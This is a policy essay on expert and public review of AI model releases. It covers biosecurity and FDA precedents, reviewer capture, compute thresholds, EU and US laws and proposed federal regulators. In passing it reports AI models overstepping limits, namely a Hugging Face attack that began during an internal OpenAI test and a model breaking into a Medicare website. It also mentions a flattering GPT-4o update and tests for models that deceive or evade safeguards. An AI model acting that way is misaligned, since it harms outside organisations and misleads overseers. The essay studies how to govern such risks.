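Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at Harvard University, replied in 2003 with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. Her broader view is that knowledge and political order develop together, which she calls co-production. *States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2004) uses case studies to argue that the ways people know the world are inseparable from the ways they try to organise and control it.

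If she is right, drawing the line between a technical phase and a political phase is a political choice. A company that asks its reviewers about biological weapons but not about lost jobs has already decided which harms count as risks. The public would then need a say in choosing the questions before specialists start to answer them.

Critics object that this tradition undermines itself. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, complains that Jasanoff casts doubt on experts' authority without explaining why anyone should believe her own claims. This objection is stronger against the most sweeping versions of the view than against the modest point about who chooses the questions, which can be true even if the specialists' answers are completely reliable.

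In a reply to their critics, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) wrote that both sides want to protect expertise from the new US government but still have three clear disagreements.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two laboratories altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. They submitted their papers to Science and Nature.

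The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, read the papers before publication. In December it recommended that the journals publish the main finding, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so that health officials would be warned. It also recommended leaving out details that would let attackers make the virus.

The researchers then presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, clarified several points and revised their papers. NSABB met again in closed session on March 29 and 30. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority and minority in the second vote disagreed on several points.

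| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not. The altered viruses did not seem both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes. They seemed to spread through the air and to be about as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would publication help public health? | It might improve surveillance and preparation for a pandemic | Probably not soon. Existing surveillance could not catch such a virus before it spread |
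| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage it | It is essential, but the benefits of publishing would be slow to arrive |

*Source: NSABB.*

The first disagreement was about facts. Eighteen well-informed people read the same paper and came to opposite conclusions about how dangerous the viruses were, and a public vote would not have shown who was right. The third was about foreign relations. The majority feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information useful to public health, and flu researchers have no special authority on that question. The board considered both kinds of question together in private, and the US health secretary accepted its recommendations on April 20.

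One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, thought officials had steered the meeting. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his leaked letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that had organised it. (Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) He made four main complaints:

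- The experts who explained how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
- Nobody from front-line surveillance of H5N1 spoke, although the supposed benefit to surveillance was a main argument for publishing.
- The classified security briefing was "useless" and ignored careless or rogue scientists.
- No speaker presented data on whether the mutations would help anyone develop vaccines or drugs.

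Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected the charge of bias, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week earlier and sent no comments. She also said that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had covered surveillance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. In her view, the board had not simply changed its mind about the old papers, because it had judged revised ones.

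Patterson's reply is convincing on the agenda but weaker on conflicts of interest. Osterholm had asked for disinterested experts, and she answered that the board's own members were impartial specialists. The NIH was also organising a review of research it had funded. None of this shows that anyone acted in bad faith, and Osterholm said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

Reviewers also had to get basic facts from scientists with a stake in the outcome. Sandman (2012) accused both sides of using evidence as ammunition. He singled out Fouchier for making very different claims about his virus depending on whether he wanted to attract interest or calm people down.

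The review also came late. CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012) reports that Representative Jim Sensenbrenner asked the White House why the board had considered misuse only after the experiments were finished. The board agreed that reviewers should identify such risks early in a project. It also wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with people who needed them, but Patterson wrote that officials had concluded they could not build one quickly, if at all. Without managed access, the board had few options between full publication and withholding the details from everyone.

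### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much more open procedure. Before it decides whether to approve a drug, it can ask an advisory committee of outside specialists, usually joined by representatives of patients, the community and industry. The process has five steps:

1. The FDA decides whether the drug needs a committee at all.
2. It assembles the members. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, distinguish permanent members, who generally serve for several years, from temporary ones, who join for a particular meeting because of their expertise. Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*, explain that the FDA checks members' disclosure statements for financial conflicts that could disqualify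 them.
3. FDA staff publish briefing papers with their own analysis.
4. The committee meets in public, as the law requires with rare exceptions, and many meetings give outsiders time to speak.
5. The members usually vote, and the FDA then makes the decision.

The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes, but it generally does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes the study could compare with a later decision, the FDA's action matched 262, or 88%. Earlier studies found agreement of 72% for new drugs from 1997 to 2006, and 78% for votes from 2008 to 2015. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depended on how long the researchers waited after the vote.

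| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's position matched the vote after one year | FDA's position matched the vote in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

*Source: Daval and colleagues. The last column leaves out votes that a later committee vote replaced.*

By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 drugs that a committee had voted against. The median wait between a negative vote and an approval was almost two years, so the agency may have been responding to new evidence rather than defying the committee. However, it rarely called the committee back to consider any new evidence. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals.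 The counts are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show why officials did not call another meeting.

Even 88% agreement doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, or may predict what it was going to do anyway. The FDA may also arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants.

The FDA also chooses when to ask for a committee's advice. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Over a similar period, the share of newly approved drugs that a committee had reviewed fell from more than half to 6%. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that new leaders at the agency cut back the meetings further in spring 2025. *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (Manalac, 2026) reports that a drug committee met on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap. An agency can avoid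 unwelcome advice by not requesting it, and an AI company can do the same.

### The peptide panel

An FDA committee's vote in July 2026 showed how much depends on who the members are. The committee considered whether specialised pharmacies could make seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of healing injuries or slowing ageing. The standard of evidence for this decision was much lower than for a drug approval. Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the FDA had banned four of the seven three years earlier over safety concerns.

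FDA scientists advised the agency's panel to reject all seven peptides under review, but the panel backed six. For some of the seven, the scientists couldn't find a single published clinical study in humans. AP's *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) reports that earlier panels, mostly university researchers, had turned down a string of similar substances.

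HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026) describes eight members who joined the panel just before the meeting. The office of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a supporter of peptides, had nominated them, and six of them had sold peptide products. The first peptide passed by 8 votes to 6, with all six sellers in favour. Without their votes, it would have lost by 6 to 2.

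The health department replied that every member had passed the FDA's usual ethics review. But *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (HealthDay, 2026) quotes Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, as saying that a reputable panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the vote. If both are right, the ethics rules allowed a panel that many outsiders would not trust.

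Some who voted yes were also answering a different question from the one the scientists had addressed. Asare Christian, a panel member who runs a clinic that advertises peptide treatments, told NPR, "I think it's about patient access" (*FDA panel supports broadening access to peptides popular on the gray market*, 2026). Supporters argued that people already buy unlabelled vials online, so regulated production would be safer. That is a serious argument about which risk to accept, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about what the peptides do, and many of the people making it stood to profit.

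The problem was visible because anyone could read the staff's advice, look up the members' businesses and see how they voted. This openness did not change the result, although the FDA still has to make the final decision through a formal process that could last into 2028.

### How a developer can influence its reviewers

Capture happens when reviewers come to serve the interests of those they are supposed to check. A developer can influence a review by choosing the reviewers, paying them or binding them to secrecy, so capture can happen even when the reviewers are honest and nobody bribes them.

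The choice of reviewers can greatly affect whether a panel objects to a release. If 30 of 100 qualified experts would object, a panel of five drawn at random has about a 16% chance of including none of them. If the developer instead draws five, also at random, from 20 experts it already knows and likes working with, only two of whom would object, that chance rises to about 55%. Every reviewer gives an honest opinion in both cases, and the developer may not realise it has done anything wrong.

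DeepMind chose its own advisers on AlphaFold, so its report that many experts favoured open access is hard to interpret without knowing whom it left out. A developer can have good reasons for picking people it knows, such as their skill and discretion. Someone else can still choose the advisers, or the developer can publish its selection criteria.

Payment creates a similar pressure, because a reviewer who depends on one client may hesitate to lose it. A reviewer can refuse payment, as METR does, but it then needs another source of money and still depends on developers for continued access. Demis Hassabis has proposed a testing body funded mostly by AI companies, which would let the industry pay for reviews without each company choosing and paying its own examiner. The reviewers would not depend on a single developer, though they might still favour the industry as a whole.

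Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but it can hide disagreement. The biosecurity board met in closed session and still published its vote and the minority's reasons, without revealing how to make a virus. An AI developer could do the same for a confidential review. If reviewers aren't allowed to say that they objected, outsiders can't tell a unanimous panel from one that the company overruled.

### When public pressure misleads

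Taking the decision away from selected experts doesn't guarantee a better one. Many people have strong views about AI without knowing much about a particular model. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent but agree much less about what it should do or who should be in charge. He cites a survey in which they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. This suggests that many of the people public scrutiny is meant to represent would rather leave much of the work to specialists.

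Organised interests can also speak in the public's name. Hours of public comment at the peptide meeting came from compounding pharmacies, telehealth companies and others in the business. Patients with no money at stake are less likely to spend two days at a hearing. Elizabeth Rebello, an anaesthesiologist on the panel, worried that it was responding to "market induced demand" instead of solid science. AI companies have far more money than peptide clinics to spend on shaping opinion, and their critics can also organise campaigns.

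Collins and Evans observe that political decisions move faster than scientific agreement, so officials often have to act before experts agree. But politics can be very slow compared with software, since a legislature may take years to pass a law while a developer can release several models in one year. Public pressure can force a quick correction when a failure is obvious, as it was with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it is a poor way to settle a detailed question about a model that comes out next month.

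### Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' panel is meant to avoid some of these problems. Organisers select ordinary people at random, give them time and information, and ask them for recommendations. Random selection makes it hard for a company or campaign group to fill the seats with its supporters, and members can learn from discussion before they decide.

The European Union held a citizens' panel in autumn 2026 that discussed AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months. They discussed AI alongside social media, political transparency, education and several other subjects, then gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. More than 500 local events and an online platform supplied further ideas.

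The panel shows that people from many countries can deliberate and agree on proposals, but it is too early to say whether those proposals will change anything. The European Commission welcomed them and said they would inform its work on democracy, which commits it to very little. The panel also did not test whether citizens could handle a release decision, since AI was only one of its subjects and nobody asked it to judge a particular model.

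Even a random sample can miss small groups whose views matter. If the organisers draw 150 names entirely at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about a 22% chance of getting no seat. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they have to decide which groups deserve one. They also choose the topic and the expert speakers, so they could steer a citizens' panel much as Osterholm thought officials had steered the biosecurity board.

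Campaigners want to make such panels a regular part of AI policy. Citizens' Track on AI calls for local assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and in September it was designing a toolkit for communities. Panels seem best suited to broad questions that will matter for years, such as whether companies should be allowed to publish the weights of models that could help an attacker. A panel that needs three months to do its work could set a general limit on risk in advance, and specialists could then estimate whether each new model stays within it.

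In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis also divides the work between specialists and society, but differently. He gives the testing of advanced models to technical experts. He says wider questions, such as what values people want to live by and how an economy without scarcity would work, "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But he would eventually require the most advanced models to pass the experts' tests before release in the United States. Whoever sets the pass mark would then decide how much risk the public has to accept.

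## Release rules for narrow and for broad systems

A rule for releasing AI models has to define which models it covers. Current laws mostly base this on the amount of computing power used in training. Some newer proposals rely on capability tests, and many older laws apply to particular uses. Each approach misses some models, and biological models are especially likely to fall outside the rules.

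### Computing power, capability and use

Regulators measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does while training a model. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, so it knows early whether a rule will apply.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models by the American think tank CSIS, gives the main thresholds. California's main duties cover models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and whose developers have annual revenue of at least $500 million. New York adopted the same test. The European Union's strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list contained three models above the American compute threshold and about 18 above the European one. The true numbers may be higher, because Epoch AI can count only the models for which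 it has a compute estimate.

Computing power is easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues argue that it is a poor proxy for harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, similarly feared that a fixed threshold would come to cover routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

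New York's legislators tried to allow for this by covering cheaper models made through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. They later dropped the provision, probably because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. European regulators have more flexibility. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate other models (European Commission, 2025). California considered letting its attorney general propose smaller developers for coverage, subject to the legislature's approval, but abandoned the idea.

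A rule can instead depend on what a model can do. Hassabis wants a standards body to set benchmarks and treat any model that scores high enough as frontier. Such a rule is tied more closely to the danger, but a developer has to build and test a model before knowing whether the rule applies. The rule also needs good tests, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that benchmarks become outdated as models improve and that evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are.

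Rules about how a model is used don't require classifying the model. A law against discrimination in hiring can apply equally to an employer who sorts applications with a chatbot and to one who uses a simple scoring program. Wang and colleagues prefer this approach for most harms. But such rules do little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon, because that person has already decided to break the law.

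### Why biological models fall outside the rules

President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required companies to tell the federal government about models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to share their red-teaming results but did not need approval to release a model. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2. California and New York later adopted the general threshold without the biological one.

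Evo 2 shows how much the lower threshold matters. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each unit of data, so training this version took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover Evo 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, most models | More than 10^26 FLOP | No |
| 2023 US order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 FLOP | It would have, but Trump rescinded it |
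| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, images or video | Unclear |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Not by computing power |
| California and New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | No |

The European entry is unclear because Evo 2 exceeds the first threshold but generates DNA. The law firm Freshfields describes the EU's test as an "indicative criterion", and the AI Act's definition is broader, covering models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A regulator could argue that a model of all known life qualifies, and the developer could reply that the model's tasks are all in biology.

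Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that developers of biological AI may reasonably conclude that the EU's AI Act does not apply to them and leave out the safeguards it requires. This would be odd, since the Act recognises biological risks as a systemic threat. The Commission's power to designate smaller models may not help, because it applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

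Restoring the lower threshold would close part of the gap, but it would be a crude rule. A large model of plant genomes could exceed the threshold, while a smaller model trained on dangerous viruses might not. A better rule for biology would also depend on the model's training data.

### The European rules

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act gives little guidance on how to do this, so a voluntary code of practice supplies the details.

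Companies that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. CSIS reports that the industry thought that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who helped draft the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The Act also creates a scientific panel of experts. The European Commission selects them, and they must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, Article 90 allows it to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can then investigate. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

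The panel can start an inquiry but cannot block a release. It still has two advantages over the experts DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold. The developer does not choose the panel's members, and their warnings go to an authority that can act on them. But a warning about open weights could come too late.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws require large developers to report safety incidents and to publish a plan, which they may redact, for managing catastrophic risks. None of the laws requires a regulator's approval before a release. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes California's approach as a choice of transparency over control.

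California and New York leave outside evaluation optional but require developers to disclose whether they used it. Legislators in both states tried to make it compulsory but gave up during negotiations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois will require yearly independent audits from January 1, 2028, under a law that the governor signed on July 6 and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

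An annual audit could reveal that a company broke its own safety plan, but the company may release several models between audits. To address danger before release, the Illinois law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026, which began during a test inside OpenAI, shows why these summaries could be useful.

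The states define catastrophe narrowly, as an event that causes about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. An update that makes a model too flattering, like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025, would probably fall outside the states' definition, but European regulators might have grounds to ask about it.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. New York allows 72 hours and California usually allows 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. For Illinois, CSIS gives a deadline of 15 days, but Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), published after the governor signed the law, gives 72 hours. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A rule like Europe's would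 only partly have remedied OpenAI's late disclosure of the Medicare breach, because it requires the developer to tell a regulator, not the organisation whose website the model broke into.

State AI laws can affect the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. But the federal government could still override these laws, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some may face such a challenge.

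### How Washington has delayed releases

No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the government found other ways to delay releases. Trump signed an executive order that month setting up voluntary testing before release. LawAI reports that the National Security Agency leads the testing programme, which examines how well models can carry out cyberattacks. On June 12, the government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

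Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models, without any established rules. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. The public got the model after further negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

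Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House AI policy staff member, argues that the nominally voluntary programme in practice requires companies to get a licence, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knows how to qualify for one. The writer agrees that the security concerns are serious but doubts that the administration has enough technical staff to write a good standard soon. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a model failed a safety test or its developer lost a negotiation.

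### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29 asks much less of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk of cyberattacks or of chemical and biological weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
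3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies don't have to publish the audit results. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use different methods, and the public might never see results it could compare.

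The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds little in the four commitments that the leading companies had not already promised. It says a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards could matter more. Competition law may forbid rivals from jointly slowing their work, and a lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of doing so. The accord might give the companies some protection, though nobody has established that it does.

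At the December 3 meeting with the White House, the companies set dates for the accord's outside audits and board reviews. CNA reports that they also promised to form the internal teams by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but the accord has no penalty for breaking them.

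| Arrangement | Who reviews | What the public can read | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, plus outside evaluators for most models if it has signed the code | The safety plan, sometimes redacted or summarised | The developer. The Commission can order restrictions or withdrawal if it finds a serious risk |
| California and New York laws | The developer. Outside evaluation is optional | The safety plan and whether outsiders took part | The developer. No approval is necessary |
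| Illinois law | The developer, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The safety plan, reports before release and information about the audits | The developer. No approval is necessary |
| White House accord | The developer and an outside auditor that it hires | Whatever the company chooses to publish | The developer |

### Hassabis, Amodei and Altman

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies proposed stronger arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release but disagreed about who should have the final say.

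Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. A similar standards body for AI would work as follows:

1. The body sets benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, and updates them as models improve.
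2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models with federal agencies and national laboratories. It looks for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
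5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix critical flaws.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model much later and still comply. Even the full 30 days would be shorter than Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI or Apollo Research's four-month one. Thirty days should be enough to run tests the body has prepared in advance, but not to investigate many unexpected results. Hassabis proposes that the body revise its tests often, perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret tests of its own so that developers could not train models to pass them.

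The rules would cover frontier models from any country, with open or closed weights. All other models would be exempt, and Hassabis mentions those from startups and universities. The exemption would spare small developers much work. But a university's model of viral genomes might never count as frontier, because it can't answer the questions in a general benchmark. Hassabis includes biological threats in his tests, but only models that qualify as frontier would be tested. The body could solve this by setting separate benchmarks for biological models.

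Amodei wants a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. From its first day, the agency could block the release of a dangerous model, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary review.

Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks how countries use nuclear technology, as a precedent. He proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would set safety standards and certify countries and companies. Countries and companies that failed to comply could lose access to the most advanced models and to markets.

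### Objections to the three proposals

Critics of Hassabis's plan have focused on who would pay. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", FINRA labelled none, though a consulting firm that advises on lawsuits against brokers thought at least 13 deserved the label.

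This is evidence that industry funding can coincide with weak enforcement, but it doesn't show that the funding caused the weak enforcement. Hassabis would guard against capture by giving independent members a majority on the board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's composition is enough, because its public members' interests can change over time. They would instead use money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations.

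Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit both funding and model access for several years in a single agreement, so that a developer could not keep paying for the body while showing it less. Such an agreement would address a weakness of current testing, in which evaluators need a new invitation for each model.

Another objection concerns enforcement. Bengio sees the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wants a clear and precise plan for making it compulsory. Hassabis says only that this "could quickly follow" once the tests work, and gives no date or measure of success. A company that disliked the results could keep arguing that the tests were not ready. Amodei's agency would avoid this problem, but it might have to make binding decisions before anyone had developed reliable tests. Officials did something similar in June, when they stopped an Anthropic release before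 they had agreed on the rules.

A national body also has limited reach. Kahn points out that a country could develop a dangerous model for its own armed forces without selling it in the United States. Altman's forum is meant to deal with other governments, but they would have to accept American leadership. Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies to hesitate to trust an industry-funded American body, and recommend reserving seats for those allies.

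All three proposals could also favour the companies whose leaders made them. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process, which most startups and open-source developers lack. Hassabis's exemption protects a small developer only until it builds a frontier model and begins to compete with the largest companies. A public fund for testing, or fees that depend on revenue, would reduce the burden on small developers without exempting dangerous models.

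### What has changed since October

Hassabis hoped that his standards body would be working by the end of 2026, and in July the Trump administration was considering a version of it. In October the administration instead set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials, to coordinate its AI policy. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the group's vice chair, Scott Kupor, told an interviewer the group was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. The group has since met with the companies about the voluntary accord.

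Congress has moved towards stronger rules but has not enacted any. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, the leading proposals no longer overrode stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they assign the testing differently:

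- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would have independent organisations do the evaluations and would require approval before release.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

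An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act included two useful checks. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a new Commerce Department official would license the independent organisations. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether those organisations remained independent of the companies they examined, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Companies can gradually capture the organisations that examine them, so a yearly check makes more sense than a single check at licensing.

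The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Democrats won control of both houses in November and want stricter rules, while Trump has repeatedly rejected new ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

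### Rules for four releases

A release rule should depend on how many things a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Broad models need more public scrutiny, because no panel can anticipate all their uses. Models that could cause severe harm need a stronger check before release, because the public might find the danger too late. The table applies this reasoning to three real models and a hypothetical chatbot that anyone can download and run on a laptop, and that is far behind the best models at hacking and biology.

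| | AlphaFold 2 | Evo 2 | Modest open-weight chatbot | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad |
| Severity of plausible harm | Low | Potentially high | Low to moderate | High |
| Who should review | Biologists and biosecurity specialists whom the developer chooses | Biosecurity specialists whom a funder or public body chooses | The developer before release, then the public | Government testers and independent evaluators whom OpenAI does not choose |
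| With what access | The release plan and a working model | The weights, details of the training data and the right to fine-tune | For the public, the weights and documentation | A version without filters, internal records and staff |
| What to publish | Code, weights, accuracy tests and a summary of the advice, including dissent | Methods and overall findings, but no hazardous details | Weights, test results and known faults | Findings and dissent before release, with reasons for any redactions |
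| Who may block release | The developer | A public biosecurity body, for the weights only | The developer | A regulator with published criteria, subject to appeal |
| What to watch afterwards | Tools that others build from the code | Attempts to restore missing abilities, and new laboratory results | Altered versions, scams and unexpected uses | What the model's agents do, and any incidents |

*Author's analysis. These are recommendations, not a description of current law.*

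**AlphaFold 2** needs only a light rule, because the danger was low and the benefit of free access was large. DeepMind could easily have improved the review by publishing any disagreement. One can argue for a stricter rule because the code helped others build design tools, which carry more risk, and DeepMind could not withdraw the code once it was released. Reviewers should therefore ask what others might build from a model. But reviewing each risky design tool separately would address that danger more precisely than restricting AlphaFold 2, and restricting it would also have held back a large amount of harmless research.

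Evo 2 needs outside reviewers because nobody can withdraw its weights. They should fine-tune the model to find out how easily someone could restore the abilities that Arc tried to leave out. They should not try to make a virus to demonstrate the risk. GovAI warns that designing a new virus with such a tool and testing its danger would probably be too risky and expensive.

Scientists could fairly object that this treats a research tool as a weapon. Arc had already taken precautions, and the open weights made useful research possible. A veto would also fall mostly on universities and nonprofit organisations, which are least able to cope with delay. These are good reasons to limit the veto by making the biosecurity body decide by a fixed date and letting the release go ahead if it doesn't. The developer could offer the model through an API during the review. The body might well have approved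 Evo 2 on the evidence available in February 2025, but the people who wanted to publish it would not have made the decision.

A modest chatbot should not need review by an outside panel. Its likely harms, such as invented facts and more convincing scams, are varied and usually limited, and the public is better placed than a panel to find them. Compulsory review would mainly burden small developers. However, a model that looks modest alone may be more dangerous when combined with other software, and many small releases can add up to a large increase in risk. The developer should therefore test the chatbot with common tools and after fine-tuning, and compare its risk with the risk that existed before AI instead of with that of last month's models. If those tests reveal a serious danger, the model should no longer be treated as a modest chatbot.

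GPT-6 Astra needs both specialist review and public scrutiny in their strongest form. OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, and a company that stands to lose revenue from a delay should not be the only one able to order one. Testers should also publish their results before the release. The British institute published its figures on Astra afterwards.

The main danger of this arrangement is that a government could misuse its power to block a release. It could favour a friendly company, act on poor advice or keep a useful model from people who defend computer networks. The improvised restrictions of June 2026 make this a realistic worry. A law could reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court, and by letting defenders use the model early. The regulator would also need its own technical staff, because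 these protections would not make officials competent.

The regulator's power would also have to cover use inside the company, because the Hugging Face attack began there. Of the three bills in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test a model before its developer uses it internally.
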